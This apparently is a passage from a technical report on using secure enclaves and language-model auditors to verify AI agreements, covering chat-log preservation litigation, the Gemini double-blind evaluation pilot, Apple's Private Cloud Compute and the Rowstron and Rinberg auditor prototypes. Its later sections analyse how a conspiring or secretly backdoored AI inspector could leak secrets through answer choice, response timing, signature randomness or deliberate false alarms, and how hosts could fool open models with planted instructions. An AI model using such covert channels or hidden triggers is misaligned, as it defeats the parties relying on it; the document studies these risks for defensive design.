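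OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025 under the court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, including many chats that users had deleted months earlier, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed web domains, wherever the requests came from.

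Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) attributes the outcome to a combination of safeguards: the smaller number of chats, the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

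In their July 2026 motion, the publishers allege that OpenAI continued to delete logs after the May 2025 order. They say OpenAI had to replace over a million of the 20 million selected conversations because the originals no longer existed. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the motion mischaracterises events and relies on routine discovery practices.

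Whoever is right about the deletion, the random challenges that can expose hidden memory can also check whether a party has kept data it promised to keep. If 5 per cent of the records are missing, 100 random requests will hit a gap more than 99 per cent of the time. Random challenges cannot check a promise to delete data, because a party with a secret copy can decline to produce it.

The preservation order overrode OpenAI's normal promise to delete data, but it could only cover data that OpenAI had stored. OpenAI told business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement that the order did not affect them, because it never kept their prompts or answers. The order also exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, the versions for companies and universities. An AI inspector that works only in volatile memory, as TRIS did, would have the same legal advantage as a zero-retention service, although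 a court or government could still order the operator to start keeping records.

Two states could agree to write into their own laws that their inspection rules override domestic duties to keep evidence. But as in Wang's example, a party that had cheated would still want the records destroyed quickly. If the machine's memory is erased as soon as it gives its verdict, nobody can later check whether it read doctored logs or made a mistake. The parties could delay erasure until the time for challenging the verdict has passed, and keep the records encrypted under a key divided between them. The inspected party would then have to accept that a copy of its secrets exists throughout that period, which a dispute could prolong.

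## Enclaves that close after use: the double-blind evaluation pilots and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

When the copyright cases end, lawyers and experts must certify in writing that they have destroyed what they received. An enclave replaces that certificate with a chip's signature, but the chip signs before the secret goes in rather than after the work is over, which limits what its signature can show about erasure. Two kinds of system already depend on such signatures. In 2026 Google let outside evaluators test one of its proprietary models with questions hidden from Google, and since 2024 Apple has run language models on servers designed to retain no data from users' requests. Neither used a model as an inspector, but an AI inspector in an enclave would go through the same steps.

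### From launch to shutdown

An enclave's security depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each processor. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and that the manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys. Anyone can use the certificates to check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, a signature no longer proves that the chip is genuine.

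Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a second, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave puts in the computer's main memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave uses keys that exist only in the protected memory to encrypt whatever goes to disk.

The software loads in layers: firmware, the core of the operating system, the program that starts other services, the software that runs packaged applications, and finally the application itself. Each layer computes a hash of the next one, called a measurement, before handing over control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes hardware that records these measurements during start-up. Such hardware typically combines them into a running value,

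*mᵢ* = *H*(*mᵢ₋₁* ‖ *H*(*layerᵢ*)),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. Changing a single byte in one layer changes every value after it, and a dishonest layer that loads later cannot set the running value back to what it should have been.

Before sending any secret, each party asks the enclave for a signed report of its measurements. The report must include a nonce, a random number the party has just supplied, so that an old report cannot be reused. The inspector's typed number served the same purpose in TRIS. The party then checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the measurements match the ones it expects, and that the chip's firmware is not an old version with known flaws.

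The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated when it started. The party encrypts its data to that key, so only the software identified in the report can read it. Without this step, a host could show the party a report from a genuine enclave but collect the data on a different machine.

A matching hash is only useful if the parties know which program it belongs to. With a reproducible build, everyone who compiles the public source code gets the same file and therefore the same hash, which allows the comparison that CIVET's developers suggested. Trask and colleagues point out that the parties need not trust each other's compilers, because one honest person can expose a substituted program by publishing a mismatch. The processor's microcode and security firmware are closed, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues accept this partly because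 every customer gets the same firmware and a cloud operator cannot alter it for one victim. A government might still pressure the manufacturer. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, whose chips the two pilots used, are all American, which would matter a great deal to China in the running example.

Model weights are too large to send again for every run. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the encrypted weights sit in ordinary storage and a separate key service holds the key. The enclave sends its signed report to the key service, which checks the report and returns the key, encrypted so that only that enclave can use it. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when somebody needs to decrypt the weights. An inspecting party could protect its AI inspector in the same way, by storing 140 GB of encrypted weights on the host's disk and releasing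 a 32-byte key for each inspection.

When the enclave stops, the loss of its memory and disk keys amounts to cryptographic erasure.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

In 2024 Anthropic, the UK government's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined tested whether two parties could run an evaluation in an enclave without either showing the other its material. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops PySyft, software for computing on data that the user cannot see. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test used public stand-ins for the secrets. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's private model, and five rows from the biology dataset CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's private questions.

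Each organisation kept its material on its own server and published a mock version in the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions, then submitted it with rules for its inputs, outputs and execution. Both organisations read and signed all the code. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, and Microsoft and NVIDIA provided the services that checked its attestation. After delivering the results to the researcher, the enclave shut down, and the agreed software removed any remaining state.

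With everyone on a call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the material into the enclave, running the evaluation and returning the results took only 71 seconds, so the participants spent about 96 per cent of the time agreeing on what to run. The pilot used a public model and five rows of data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) notes that the pilot did not try to hide the model's architecture and that Anthropic could see the evaluation code. It also notes that OpenMined's procedure lets the model's owner refuse any question. Under a treaty, the inspected party could use such a veto to stop an inspection, so the two sides would have to approve the program before any dispute arose.

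### Gemini and the private prompts

The next pilot used real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran its test first, followed by the Singapore AI Safety Institute.

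AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, drawn from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore used private prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in the local context. Keeping such prompts secret guards against developers training their models on the test, whether deliberately or accidentally. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models.

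The enclave ran in Google's cloud on one machine with an Intel processor and one H100 with 80 GB of memory. Google streamed the weights into it, and AVERI sent its prompts encrypted. Google's model-serving program communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same computer without a network. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that only AVERI decrypted and graded the output from its run.

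AVERI therefore received the model's full answers, which is reasonable for a commercial model whose customers already see them. An AI inspector would need a much tighter limit on its output. A thousand answers of 500 tokens each, at 17 bits per token, could carry up to 8.5 million bits, compared with one or two for a verdict. A design from Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, would give evaluators more than AVERI received, including limited access to a model's internal activity. Tinfoil (2026), the company whose enclave platform hosts that design, says it restricts and monitors what the evaluator can export.

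### Code that AVERI could not read

Both sides in such a test may have secrets in their code as well as their data. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out parts of its program before the other reviews it. They reason that even a secret program consists of elementary operations that are not secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. A tool checks that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Each party reads the rest of the other's code, and the enclave runs only code that both have approved.

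In the Gemini pilot, some of the code that handled AVERI's unencrypted prompts was neither open to inspection nor limited to the approved list. Google's serving code relied on proprietary functions, and the team decided that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

Trask and colleagues disclose two more gaps. The source code of the enclave's operating system is open, and outsiders have validated its build process, but nobody outside Google can reproduce an individual build because the process uses private signing keys. The pilot also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report.

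These gaps matter more in combination. According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave protects its user as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. That assumption is easier to accept when the cloud provider has no interest in the secret, as in the 2024 rehearsal, where Microsoft was the provider. In the Gemini pilot, the company under evaluation also owned the cloud, built the operating system and vouched for the attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if one party controls the build, the others cannot be sure what is in the finished program, even if they have read its source code.

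None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts. The pilot protected AVERI well against the more ordinary danger that Google's systems would log the prompts and someone would later train a model on them by accident. It was much weaker against a host determined to cheat, which is the main concern under a treaty.

The evaluators also had to trust Google about which model they were testing. The signed report covers the software that loads at the start, but Google streamed in the weights afterwards. Trask and colleagues describe no check that these weights matched those of the public Gemini model. Beers and Toner list model substitution as something that future systems could guard against. The agreed program could compute a hash of the weights and include it in the results, but Google would then have to prove that its public service was running weights with the same hash.

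Larger models would add more places where secrets could remain. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would alone fill the memory of 25 H100s. Each accelerator would need attestation and an encrypted connection to the others, and someone would have to account for all of their memory at the end. Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between processors in a large cluster might also leak information about the model.

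### What the evaluator knows after shutdown

The 2026 procedure ends when the enclave "is decommissioned". Trask and colleagues do not describe any proof of this that AVERI would receive. AVERI had its results and the signed report from before the run. It could also see the connection close, but this would look the same whether Google had stopped the enclave, paused it or lost a network link.

AVERI therefore had to infer that its prompts were gone. The inference relied on the software listed in the signed report, on the code that AVERI could not read, and on Google having stopped the enclave so that the keys disappeared. Nobody observed the deletion or the loss of the keys from outside the machine.

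The strength of this inference depends on where the secret was:

| Location of the secret | What removes it | What the other party must rely on |
|---|---|---|
| The processor's main memory | Loss of the memory key | The chip's design, and the host actually stopping the enclave |
| Disk | Loss of the disk keys | The same, and software that encrypted every file |
| The accelerator's memory | Overwriting, or loss of power | The accelerator's firmware and the host |
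| Logs and crash reports outside the enclave | Nothing that happens at shutdown | Software that never let the secret out |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that an accelerator with built-in support for confidential computing, such as the H100, decrypts data as needed and holds it unencrypted in its own private memory. Destroying the processor's key does not erase this data, which for the AI inspector in the earlier example would include the 43 GB key-value cache. The accelerator would have to clear that memory, or lose power for long enough to erase it, before another program could use it.

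Trask and colleagues note that the party that launches the enclave gets one special privilege, the ability to turn it off. The greater risk to erasure is that this party leaves it on. If a host could pause an enclave instead of stopping it, the encrypted memory would remain next to a chip that still held the key. The host could not read the memory immediately, but it could wait for someone to discover a flaw in the chip, or try a physical attack.

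The agreed program should therefore overwrite its own working data as soon as it has sent the result, without waiting for the host to act. Trask and colleagues describe such a program in their version of a classic puzzle, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The program takes both balances, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts itself down.

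The program could also sign a final message after it has overwritten the data, using the key from the first report and a new nonce from the other party. This would take almost no extra effort. The message would show that the program had reached its last step, which rules out a crash or a pause before the deletion, but not that the deletion worked properly or that no copy had left earlier.

Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help contain very capable models, because if a model altered its weights or its sandbox, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. But the chain of measurements they describe hashes each layer as it loads, so a later change in memory would not alter a report the chip had already signed. Their paper gives the example of an administrator who logs in remotely and changes the code after the other party has received the hash.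 To catch such a change, a program inside the enclave would have to keep taking measurements without the model being able to interfere. An AI inspector that writes and runs its own programs would make this harder.

Evaluators could check for a leak afterwards by giving a later Gemini model 500 of the prompts from the pilot and 500 similar ones from the unused reserve. If about 10 per cent of its answers were unsafe, a gap of four percentage points between the two groups would be roughly two standard deviations, enough to suggest that the model had trained on the old prompts. A state whose training logs had leaked would have no comparable test, because a rival could use the information without affecting any score.

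### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's service relies less on any single deletion. *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that handle requests too demanding for the model on a user's iPhone or Mac. They run a reduced version of Apple's phone operating system on Apple's own chips. Apple's central requirement is that computation be stateless, meaning a user's data leaves no trace in the system once the user has the answer.

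The program that runs the model deletes each request's data after completing the request. In case it misses something, the server also periodically recycles the areas of memory that handle user data. Data written to the server's data volume becomes unreadable at the next restart, because a security processor that Apple calls the Secure Enclave chooses a new random encryption key each time and never saves the old one. The Secure Enclave guards keys and does not run the language model. This last safeguard depends on how often the servers restart, but it works even if a bug stops the program from deleting the data.

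Apple also limits how data could leave the servers before deletion. The servers have no general-purpose logging and can send out only records whose format Apple has defined and reviewed in advance. SecurityWeek reports that Apple has released the source code of the program that filters these records. Administrators have no remote login or debugging tools, even during an outage, and the servers refuse to run code that Apple has not signed. OpenAI's engineers could erase the news publishers' search results because they controlled the machine during the inspection. An administrator of Apple's servers could still turn one off, but would have no ordinary way to read or change what was on it.

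Apple publishes the measurements of every production release of the Private Cloud Compute software in a public, append-only log, from which nobody can remove an entry without detection. An iPhone encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements appear in that log. If Apple, or someone who had broken into its systems, prepared a special version to spy on one user, that version's measurements would have to appear in the log before the user's phone would send it anything. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software itself, so a harmful release could be in use for some time before outside researchers could study it.

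A server can pass attestation and still behave unexpectedly. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27* reports that a bug in the first program to run when a server starts allowed an attacker to write files with full privileges. Attestation covered the installed software but not the configuration files that this program wrote, so a server with altered settings could have presented the correct measurements. Researchers found the bug in the virtual test environment that Apple provides for security research, and Apple fixed it and paid a $150,000 bounty. Parties to an AI agreement would have to measure every file that can change what the inspector does, including its settings and instructions.

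Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, points out that Apple's claim of statelessness can hold if the servers only run models, but not if they train them, because training retains something from the data. Better engineering cannot remove this limit, which would also apply to an AI inspector that learned from the secret records as it worked.

Apple hides users' identities from its servers and sends their requests through a relay run by another company, so an attacker who takes over one server cannot choose whose data arrives there. These protections would not help in an inspection, because everyone knows whose secrets are in the machine. Apple's hardware checks would be more useful. Apple takes high-resolution images of a server's components before sealing it and activating a tamper switch, and an outside observer monitors further checks when the server reaches the data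 centre. Inspectors of a warhead barrier would want similar checks, but they would not let the host take the only images.

In 2026 Apple began to move some of its most demanding work to Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA accelerators. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that any component that could leak user data if compromised must have attestation from at least two independent manufacturers, so a thief with one manufacturer's signing key could not fake a complete report. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer trial period. Two rival states could adapt the rule by each requiring a signature from a chip it trusts. This would make a false report harder to produce, but the states would still depend on whoever built the processor that handles the secret.

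### Logs, retention and one published audit

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's document sets out design principles and does not describe a running service. It recommends that the owner of the data be able to audit the enclave's code and confirm that nothing saves, copies or logs the data for later access. It also calls for a log outside the enclave that records every use of the key that decrypts the model, but none of the user's data. In an AI inspection, a log kept by each party's key service would show how many times an enclave had requested that party's secret. If the host crashed the inspection and restarted it in the hope of a better verdict, the log would show the extra request.

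*Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes Google's own service, which keeps a user's data until the session ends, whereas Apple deletes it after each response. Google blocks monitoring data, logs and crash dumps from leaving the protected system unless a rule specifically allows them. A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory, saved when the program fails so that engineers can find out why. An AI inspector's crash dump could contain everything in its context.

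Google publishes hashes of its server programs, while Apple also publishes the programs themselves. In the first release, outside experts could not inspect the attestation evidence, although Google planned to allow this later. Google instead hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on that review, which took 100 person-days. According to the report, the servers keep user data only in volatile memory, for as short a time as possible. Google removes user data from crash dumps "as much as possible", and no employee can open the dumps alone. The review did not cover the AMD technology that isolates the enclaves from the rest of the machine.

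Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design gives users strong protection against a malicious employee, but Google as a whole could still get the data. For example, its central system for managing computing jobs could authorise an altered server that sent a copy elsewhere but looked genuine to the user's phone. They regard this power as unavoidable because whoever designs the hardware can add a hidden way to get data out. Computing on encrypted data would avoid the problem in theory, but they estimate that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks such methods can handle.

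Protection against rogue employees removes much of the practical risk for a phone user. In a treaty inspection, however, the host state itself might cheat, and it could order a cloud company to issue the false authorisation and tell its staff to keep quiet.

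## Language-model auditors that answer only true, false or unsure

In two prototypes from 2026, a language model reads the secret files and returns only a single word or bit, far less than the full answers that evaluators received in the Gemini pilot. The idea goes back at least to January 2025, when *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* described a regulator who wants to know whether a company stores passwords unencrypted. The regulator and the company agree on a model and a prompt, the model reads the company's code and database, and the system can output only "yes" or "no". The example includes no way for the company to dispute the answer. Both 2026 prototypes keep records in case of disputes, which makes it harder to promise that the inspector's memory has been erased.

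### Tickets, hashes and four permitted answers

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system of three software agents developed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The inspecting party's agent plans the questions, and the inspected party's agent hands over files on request. The third agent, which Rowstron calls the Auditor, is the AI inspector. It is meant to run in an enclave and is the only agent that both sides have to trust.

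The inspected party starts by signing a ticket, which contains a random number for the session, the time, its public key and two limits. The limits cap how many questions the inspecting party may ask (for example, 40) and how many times the inspector may request data while working on one question (for example, 50). The enclave's attestation report covers the ticket as well as the software, so neither side can later pass the answers off as coming from a session with different limits.

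Before the inspector reads anything, the inspected party computes a hash of every file and sends a signed list of the hashes. Whenever the inspector opens a file, it computes the hash again and aborts the audit if the hashes differ. The inspected party therefore cannot alter the evidence after seeing what the inspector is looking for. However, the list does not show that the files were genuine to begin with or that none are missing.

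The inspector can list files, read a file or run a search. Each request and reply extends a chain of hashes,

*c₀* = *H*(*file list hash* ‖ *ticket*),
*cᵢ* = *H*(*cᵢ₋₁* ‖ *requestᵢ* ‖ *replyᵢ*),

which works like the chain of measurements in an enclave's start-up but covers a conversation. The inspector and the inspected party each keep their own copy of the chain and sign its latest value whenever they communicate, so any disagreement about what passed between them shows up immediately. The final value is a 256-bit fingerprint of everything the inspector asked for and received, in order.

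For each question, the inspector may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a hard-coded filter blocks anything else. The answer goes to the inspected party, which signs it together with the current chain value. The inspecting party receives a certificate only after this signature. The inspected party could block an answer it dislikes by refusing to sign, so a treaty would have to count a missing signature as a failed inspection.

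When the questions end, the inspector writes a report with the full transcript and its reasons for each answer. It encrypts the report with the inspected party's public key, so that only that party can open it, and sends a copy to both sides.

### Eighty bits per session

Rowstron limits the leakage by counting the possible answers. If a session allows *K* questions and each has |*A*| permitted answers, the answers together can carry at most

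*K* × log₂|*A*| = 40 × log₂4 = 40 × 2 = 80 bits.

This limit depends only on the filter and the question count, so it holds even if the model inside is working for the inspecting party. An honest inspector that answers only true or false reveals at most 40 bits, half the limit.

Rowstron argues that 80 bits is too little to reconstruct a long random secret. Someone who learned 80 bits of a 256-bit encryption key would still have 2¹⁷⁶ possibilities to try. But many trade secrets are much shorter than a key. Suppose a rival wants to know a model's parameter count to within 1 per cent, and knows only that it lies between 10 billion and 10 trillion. That leaves about 700 values, and each yes-or-no question can halve the number, so ten questions are enough. Cankaya reckoned that a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter, and one session's budget is at least eight times that.

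The limit also applies to one session at a time, and the sessions add up:

| Agreed output | Most it could carry |
|---|---|
| One yes or no a week for a year | 52 bits |
| One session of 40 questions with four possible answers | 80 bits |
| One such session a week for a year | 4,160 bits, or about 245 tokens of text |
| One such session a day for a year | 29,200 bits, or about 1,700 tokens |

A conspiring inspector could reveal the whole 256-bit key by the fourth session, so the parties would need a leakage budget for the whole life of the agreement. The inspector in Rowstron's design has no long-term memory, so it cannot count the questions it answered in earlier sessions. The inspected party can keep count because it issues the tickets, but it could falsely claim that the budget has run out. The parties would therefore also need a tally that both can check.

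The 80 bits cover only the words of the answers, but their timing can also carry information. In a trial of six simple questions, Rowstron's system took between 16 and 126 seconds to answer. If a conspiring inspector could choose any delay up to 20 minutes, and the inspecting party could time it to the second, each delay could carry about ten bits, five times as much as the answer. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this. Forty questions would then take more than 13 hours. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a quicker method, in which the model always generates the same number of tokens, adding padding after a short answer.

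Certificates could also leak data. The inspector's signatures are 512 bits long, and a rigged signing program could hide data in them through its choice of random numbers. This is easier to guard against than a model that leaks data, because both sides can read the signing program.

### Twenty-one codebases and the wrong paper

Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer science papers with public code, treating the code as if it were secret. The inspecting party's agent received the paper and five questions. Does the code implement the paper? Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code? Does the code seem complete and tested? Is it of production or prototype quality? Is its cryptography correct? Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes, almost all of it spent waiting for the language model.

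The expected answer to the first two questions was yes, and the system gave it in 37 of 42 cases. Rowstron reviewed the other five answers and thought they were correct. One repository lacked the Linux kernel changes that its paper depended on, another had none of the phone software its paper described, and a third, which accounted for two of the five answers, was little more than a skeleton. The last repository lacked the scripts and data needed to reproduce the results, but the paper had directed readers to a different branch for those. The system had answered correctly about the files it had, which came from the wrong branch. Under a treaty the host supplies the files, and if it supplied the wrong version, a list of hashes would only record that version.

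As a control, Rowstron ran the audits again, each with a paper chosen at random from the other 20. All 42 answers to the first two questions were now no, so the system had not just been agreeing with whatever it was given. But a mismatch between code and an unrelated paper is fairly easy to spot, whereas a state that cheated would submit records that matched its declaration almost everywhere. A harder test came about by accident when Rowstron audited the system's own code against a draft of the paper. The draft described a limit on the number of questions, which Rowstron had not yet programmed, and the system reported that the limit was missing.

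The other three questions were about the code alone, so changing the paper should have made no difference. But 18 of these 63 answers, or 29 per cent, changed between the two sets of results. Rowstron puts the figure at under 20 per cent, which is correct only as a share of all 105 answers, and attributes the changes to borderline cases. That is plausible for "production quality", but the question about cryptography is largely factual, so it is more worrying that its answer switched between yes and no for five codebases. With answers this unstable, the losing side would have good reason to demand a rerun and the winning side to refuse one.

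Rowstron also gave Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, full access to the papers, the code and the inspector's answers. Gemini CLI disagreed with 11 of the 105 answers, none of them about the first two questions. This is a weak check because both systems used the same model and may share its mistakes. In one disputed answer, the inspector had reported insecure home-made cryptography that Gemini CLI could not find. In another, it had called the skeleton repository complete, although its earlier answers had established that the main components were missing. Rowstron explains that the inspector carries nothing over from one question to the next. Forgetting between questions protects no secret from the inspecting party, which already has the earlier answers, and in this case it made the inspector less accurate.

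The narrow channel also slowed the audits. The 21 audits took about 19.5 hours in total, whereas Gemini CLI needed less than two hours with full access and some help from a person. The inspecting party's agent asked an average of 38 smaller questions per audit to answer five main ones. Seven of the audits used more than 40, and one used 54. At two bits per answer, 38 answers could carry up to 76 bits, while the five final answers could carry only ten. The parties could cut the leakage sharply by moving the planning into the enclave and releasing only the final answers, but the inspecting party would lose the chance to change course after a surprising reply.

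None of these tests used a working seal. Rowstron's computer did not support enclaves, so the inspector ran in an ordinary software container with simulated attestation. The inspector sent whatever it had read and needed analysed over the internet to a language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on Google's servers. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise and lets the inspected party supply its own account with the model's provider, so that any existing confidentiality contract applies. Shutting down the container would have erased the inspector's local files but not the key-value cache or any logs at Google. The code was public, so the tests had no secret to erase, and Rowstron did not measure whether anything remained.

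Rowstron used two formal verification tools to prove some properties of the protocol, including that an attacker on the network cannot obtain the files. Proofs of this kind cover messages, keys and signatures. They treat a secret as a single item that an attacker either has or lacks, so they would not rule out a model leaking it one answer at a time.

The private alternative is to run a smaller open model inside the enclave. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* did this with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on an Intel processor and an H100. After each computation, the enclave signs hashes of the model's weights, the inputs and the output. These signed hashes would have let AVERI check which weights it was testing. But *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* warns that enclaves on the H100 and H200 cannot guarantee that nothing remains in the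 accelerator's memory between uses.

### A plan that both sides sign

*Auditor in a box* (Rinberg, 2026) describes a prototype that runs an open model in a real enclave hosted by Tinfoil. The two sides agree on and sign a plan in advance, whereas Rowstron's inspecting party makes up its questions as it goes along. The plan lists the inputs, each step of the computation and the outputs. Each step is either Python code, whose exact text both sides sign, or a prompt for a named open model.

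Combining language-model steps with ordinary code makes sense because language models can be poor at exact checks. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* reports a test in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, had to judge whether a map-like network was correctly coloured with three colours. It recognised only 14 per cent of the correct colourings, but more often wrote a correct program for the same check. In the example of a limit on training runs, a language model could search the logs for the parameter count and the amount of training data, and ordinary code could multiply them.

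In Rinberg's worked example, a user uploads her chats, and a fictional AI company may ask only what share of them are about work. The system checks the company's question against the agreed policy. A model then sorts the chats, and a final filter removes personal details and releases only totals, with a minimum group size of three. A total for 1,000 chats can still carry about ten bits of information, because it has about 1,000 possible values. The strictest filter Rinberg proposes is a short program that releases exactly one bit per run, whatever happens inside the enclave.

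*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026) applies the same protocol to AI companies that monitor their customers for misuse. The enclave never evaluates a query outside the agreed scope, and the company cannot widen the scope without a new signature from the customer. This protects short secrets better than a budget of bits does, because the enclave would never run a question about the parameter count. But in Rinberg's example a language model checks the scope, so a carefully worded question might still get through. Rowstron suggests that the inspected party could approve each question first, which would stop improper questions but also let a guilty host refuse proper ones.

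Monitoring also requires keeping the data. A company that deletes every chat immediately can judge only one request at a time, and would miss a dangerous project split into harmless-looking pieces. Rinberg proposes keeping the chats but making them unreadable to the company. The enclave creates a key pair and publishes the public key, which the company uses to encrypt each chat, storing only the encrypted copy. The private key is tied to one chip and one approved program, and only that program can recover it after a restart.

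In Rinberg's design, the secrets survive a restart and last as long as the private key does. Apple's servers, by contrast, lose their disk key at every restart. Two rival states could make the secrets unreadable by destroying the chip together, provided that nobody had extracted the key. The key is also tied to one approved program, which makes repairs awkward. A security fix changes the program's hash, so the corrected version could not open the old data unless the faulty version first transferred the key to it.

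Rinberg acknowledges that the prototype's public demonstration lets anyone sign in as both parties and see each side's data, that a restart may lose the plans, and that nobody with a real interest in breaking the system has tried to. The prototype shows that a plan can run from start to finish in a real enclave, but it provides little evidence of how well the enclave would keep a secret from a determined opponent.

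### Practised attacks and deliberate false alarms

Both sides can download an open model. This lets the inspecting party know which model is judging the evidence, but it also lets the inspected party practise fooling its own copy, as *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* also warns. Rinberg suggests that the plan name several models and that the enclave choose one at random when the inspection starts. The inspected party would then have to fool all of them to be certain of success. Fooling two models out of five would still work 40 per cent of the time, which might tempt a state that expected to fail a real inspection anyway.

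Rinberg also suggests that each side add its own secret detector for planted instructions, which the other side cannot practise against. The detector could read the data but not change it, and could send out very little. Even so, the inspected party would have to give a program it has never read access to its secrets.

Keeping the whole inspector model secret would make it much harder to practise against, but it would also create a way to send messages. Suppose the inspecting party is a rival that supplies the model and has secretly trained it to raise a false alarm whenever the inspected company uses a particular training technique. Even if the company appeals and wins, the rival has learned that it uses the technique. A filter that allows only one bit cannot prevent this, because an alarm is one of the two permitted answers. Publishing the weights would not prevent it either, because nobody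 can yet find hidden behaviour by reading them.

The leak is only one bit per inspection, and the parties might decide to accept it. But it would be hard to detect if honest false alarms were common. Rinberg argues that a good appeals process lets the parties make the inspector more sensitive, so that it misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms. The extra false alarms would make it harder to tell when a dishonest model was leaking information.

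One reply is to have several models vote. Five developers in five countries could each supply a model, and a simple gate would release only the majority's answer. Three models would then have to collude to control the result. Two could still control it occasionally, when an honest model happened to make the mistake they needed. If each honest model raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of inspections, independently of the others, at least one of the three honest models will do so in about 14 per cent. Voting therefore makes the channel unreliable but does not close it.

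A vote would also reduce honest mistakes. If five independent models each erred 5 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong about once in 860 inspections. Real models learn from much the same text and would probably share some of their mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. The individual votes would have to stay inside the machine, because five separate answers could carry five bits. There would also be five key-value caches to erase.

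### Who can open the records

The two designs keep different records in case someone disputes a verdict:

| Record | Who holds it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Rowstron's log of every exchange with the inspector | The inspected party | The inspected party, and a court that can compel it |
| Rowstron's report with the inspector's reasons | Both sides, encrypted | The inspected party |
| Rowstron's signed certificates | The inspecting party | Anyone it shows them to |
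| Rinberg's encrypted data | The party that collected it | The approved program in the enclave |
| Rinberg's ledger of signatures, verdicts and appeals | The public | Everyone |

Rinberg's appeals take place inside the enclave. A party that thinks the inspector has wrongly flagged it has a fixed time to respond. It can make a small correction to the data, such as fixing a misspelling, and rerun the same check. Or it can propose a second question whose answer would clear up the misunderstanding, for example by showing that what looked like a public figure's name is a product name. Rinberg reasons that if the flag is wrong, evidence must exist that proves it, and the innocent party has every reason to produce it.

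The appeals process works well for a misread name, but less well for a state accused of hiding a training run, because its defence would have to account for all its chips. Rinberg makes a similar distinction between proving that an agreed check took place and proving that nothing else is going on, and would have human auditors return periodically to look over the whole system for the second. The appeals process also doesn't help an inspecting party when the inspector misses a violation, because that party never sees the data and so can't know that anything was missed.

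Letting the accused edit the data would also conflict with Rowstron's fixed hashes. The parties could resolve this by keeping the original file and treating the correction as a separate exhibit. Rinberg's public ledger lists every rejected appeal, to discourage a guilty party from trying one edit after another. When an appeal succeeds, a language model in the enclave adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name."

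That summary could leak more than the verdict. At 17 bits per token, five tokens could carry 85 bits, more than Rowstron's limit allows for a whole session, and the ledger is public. A fixed list of 16 reasons would work nearly as well and carry only four bits. The outcome of each appeal should also count towards the leakage budget.

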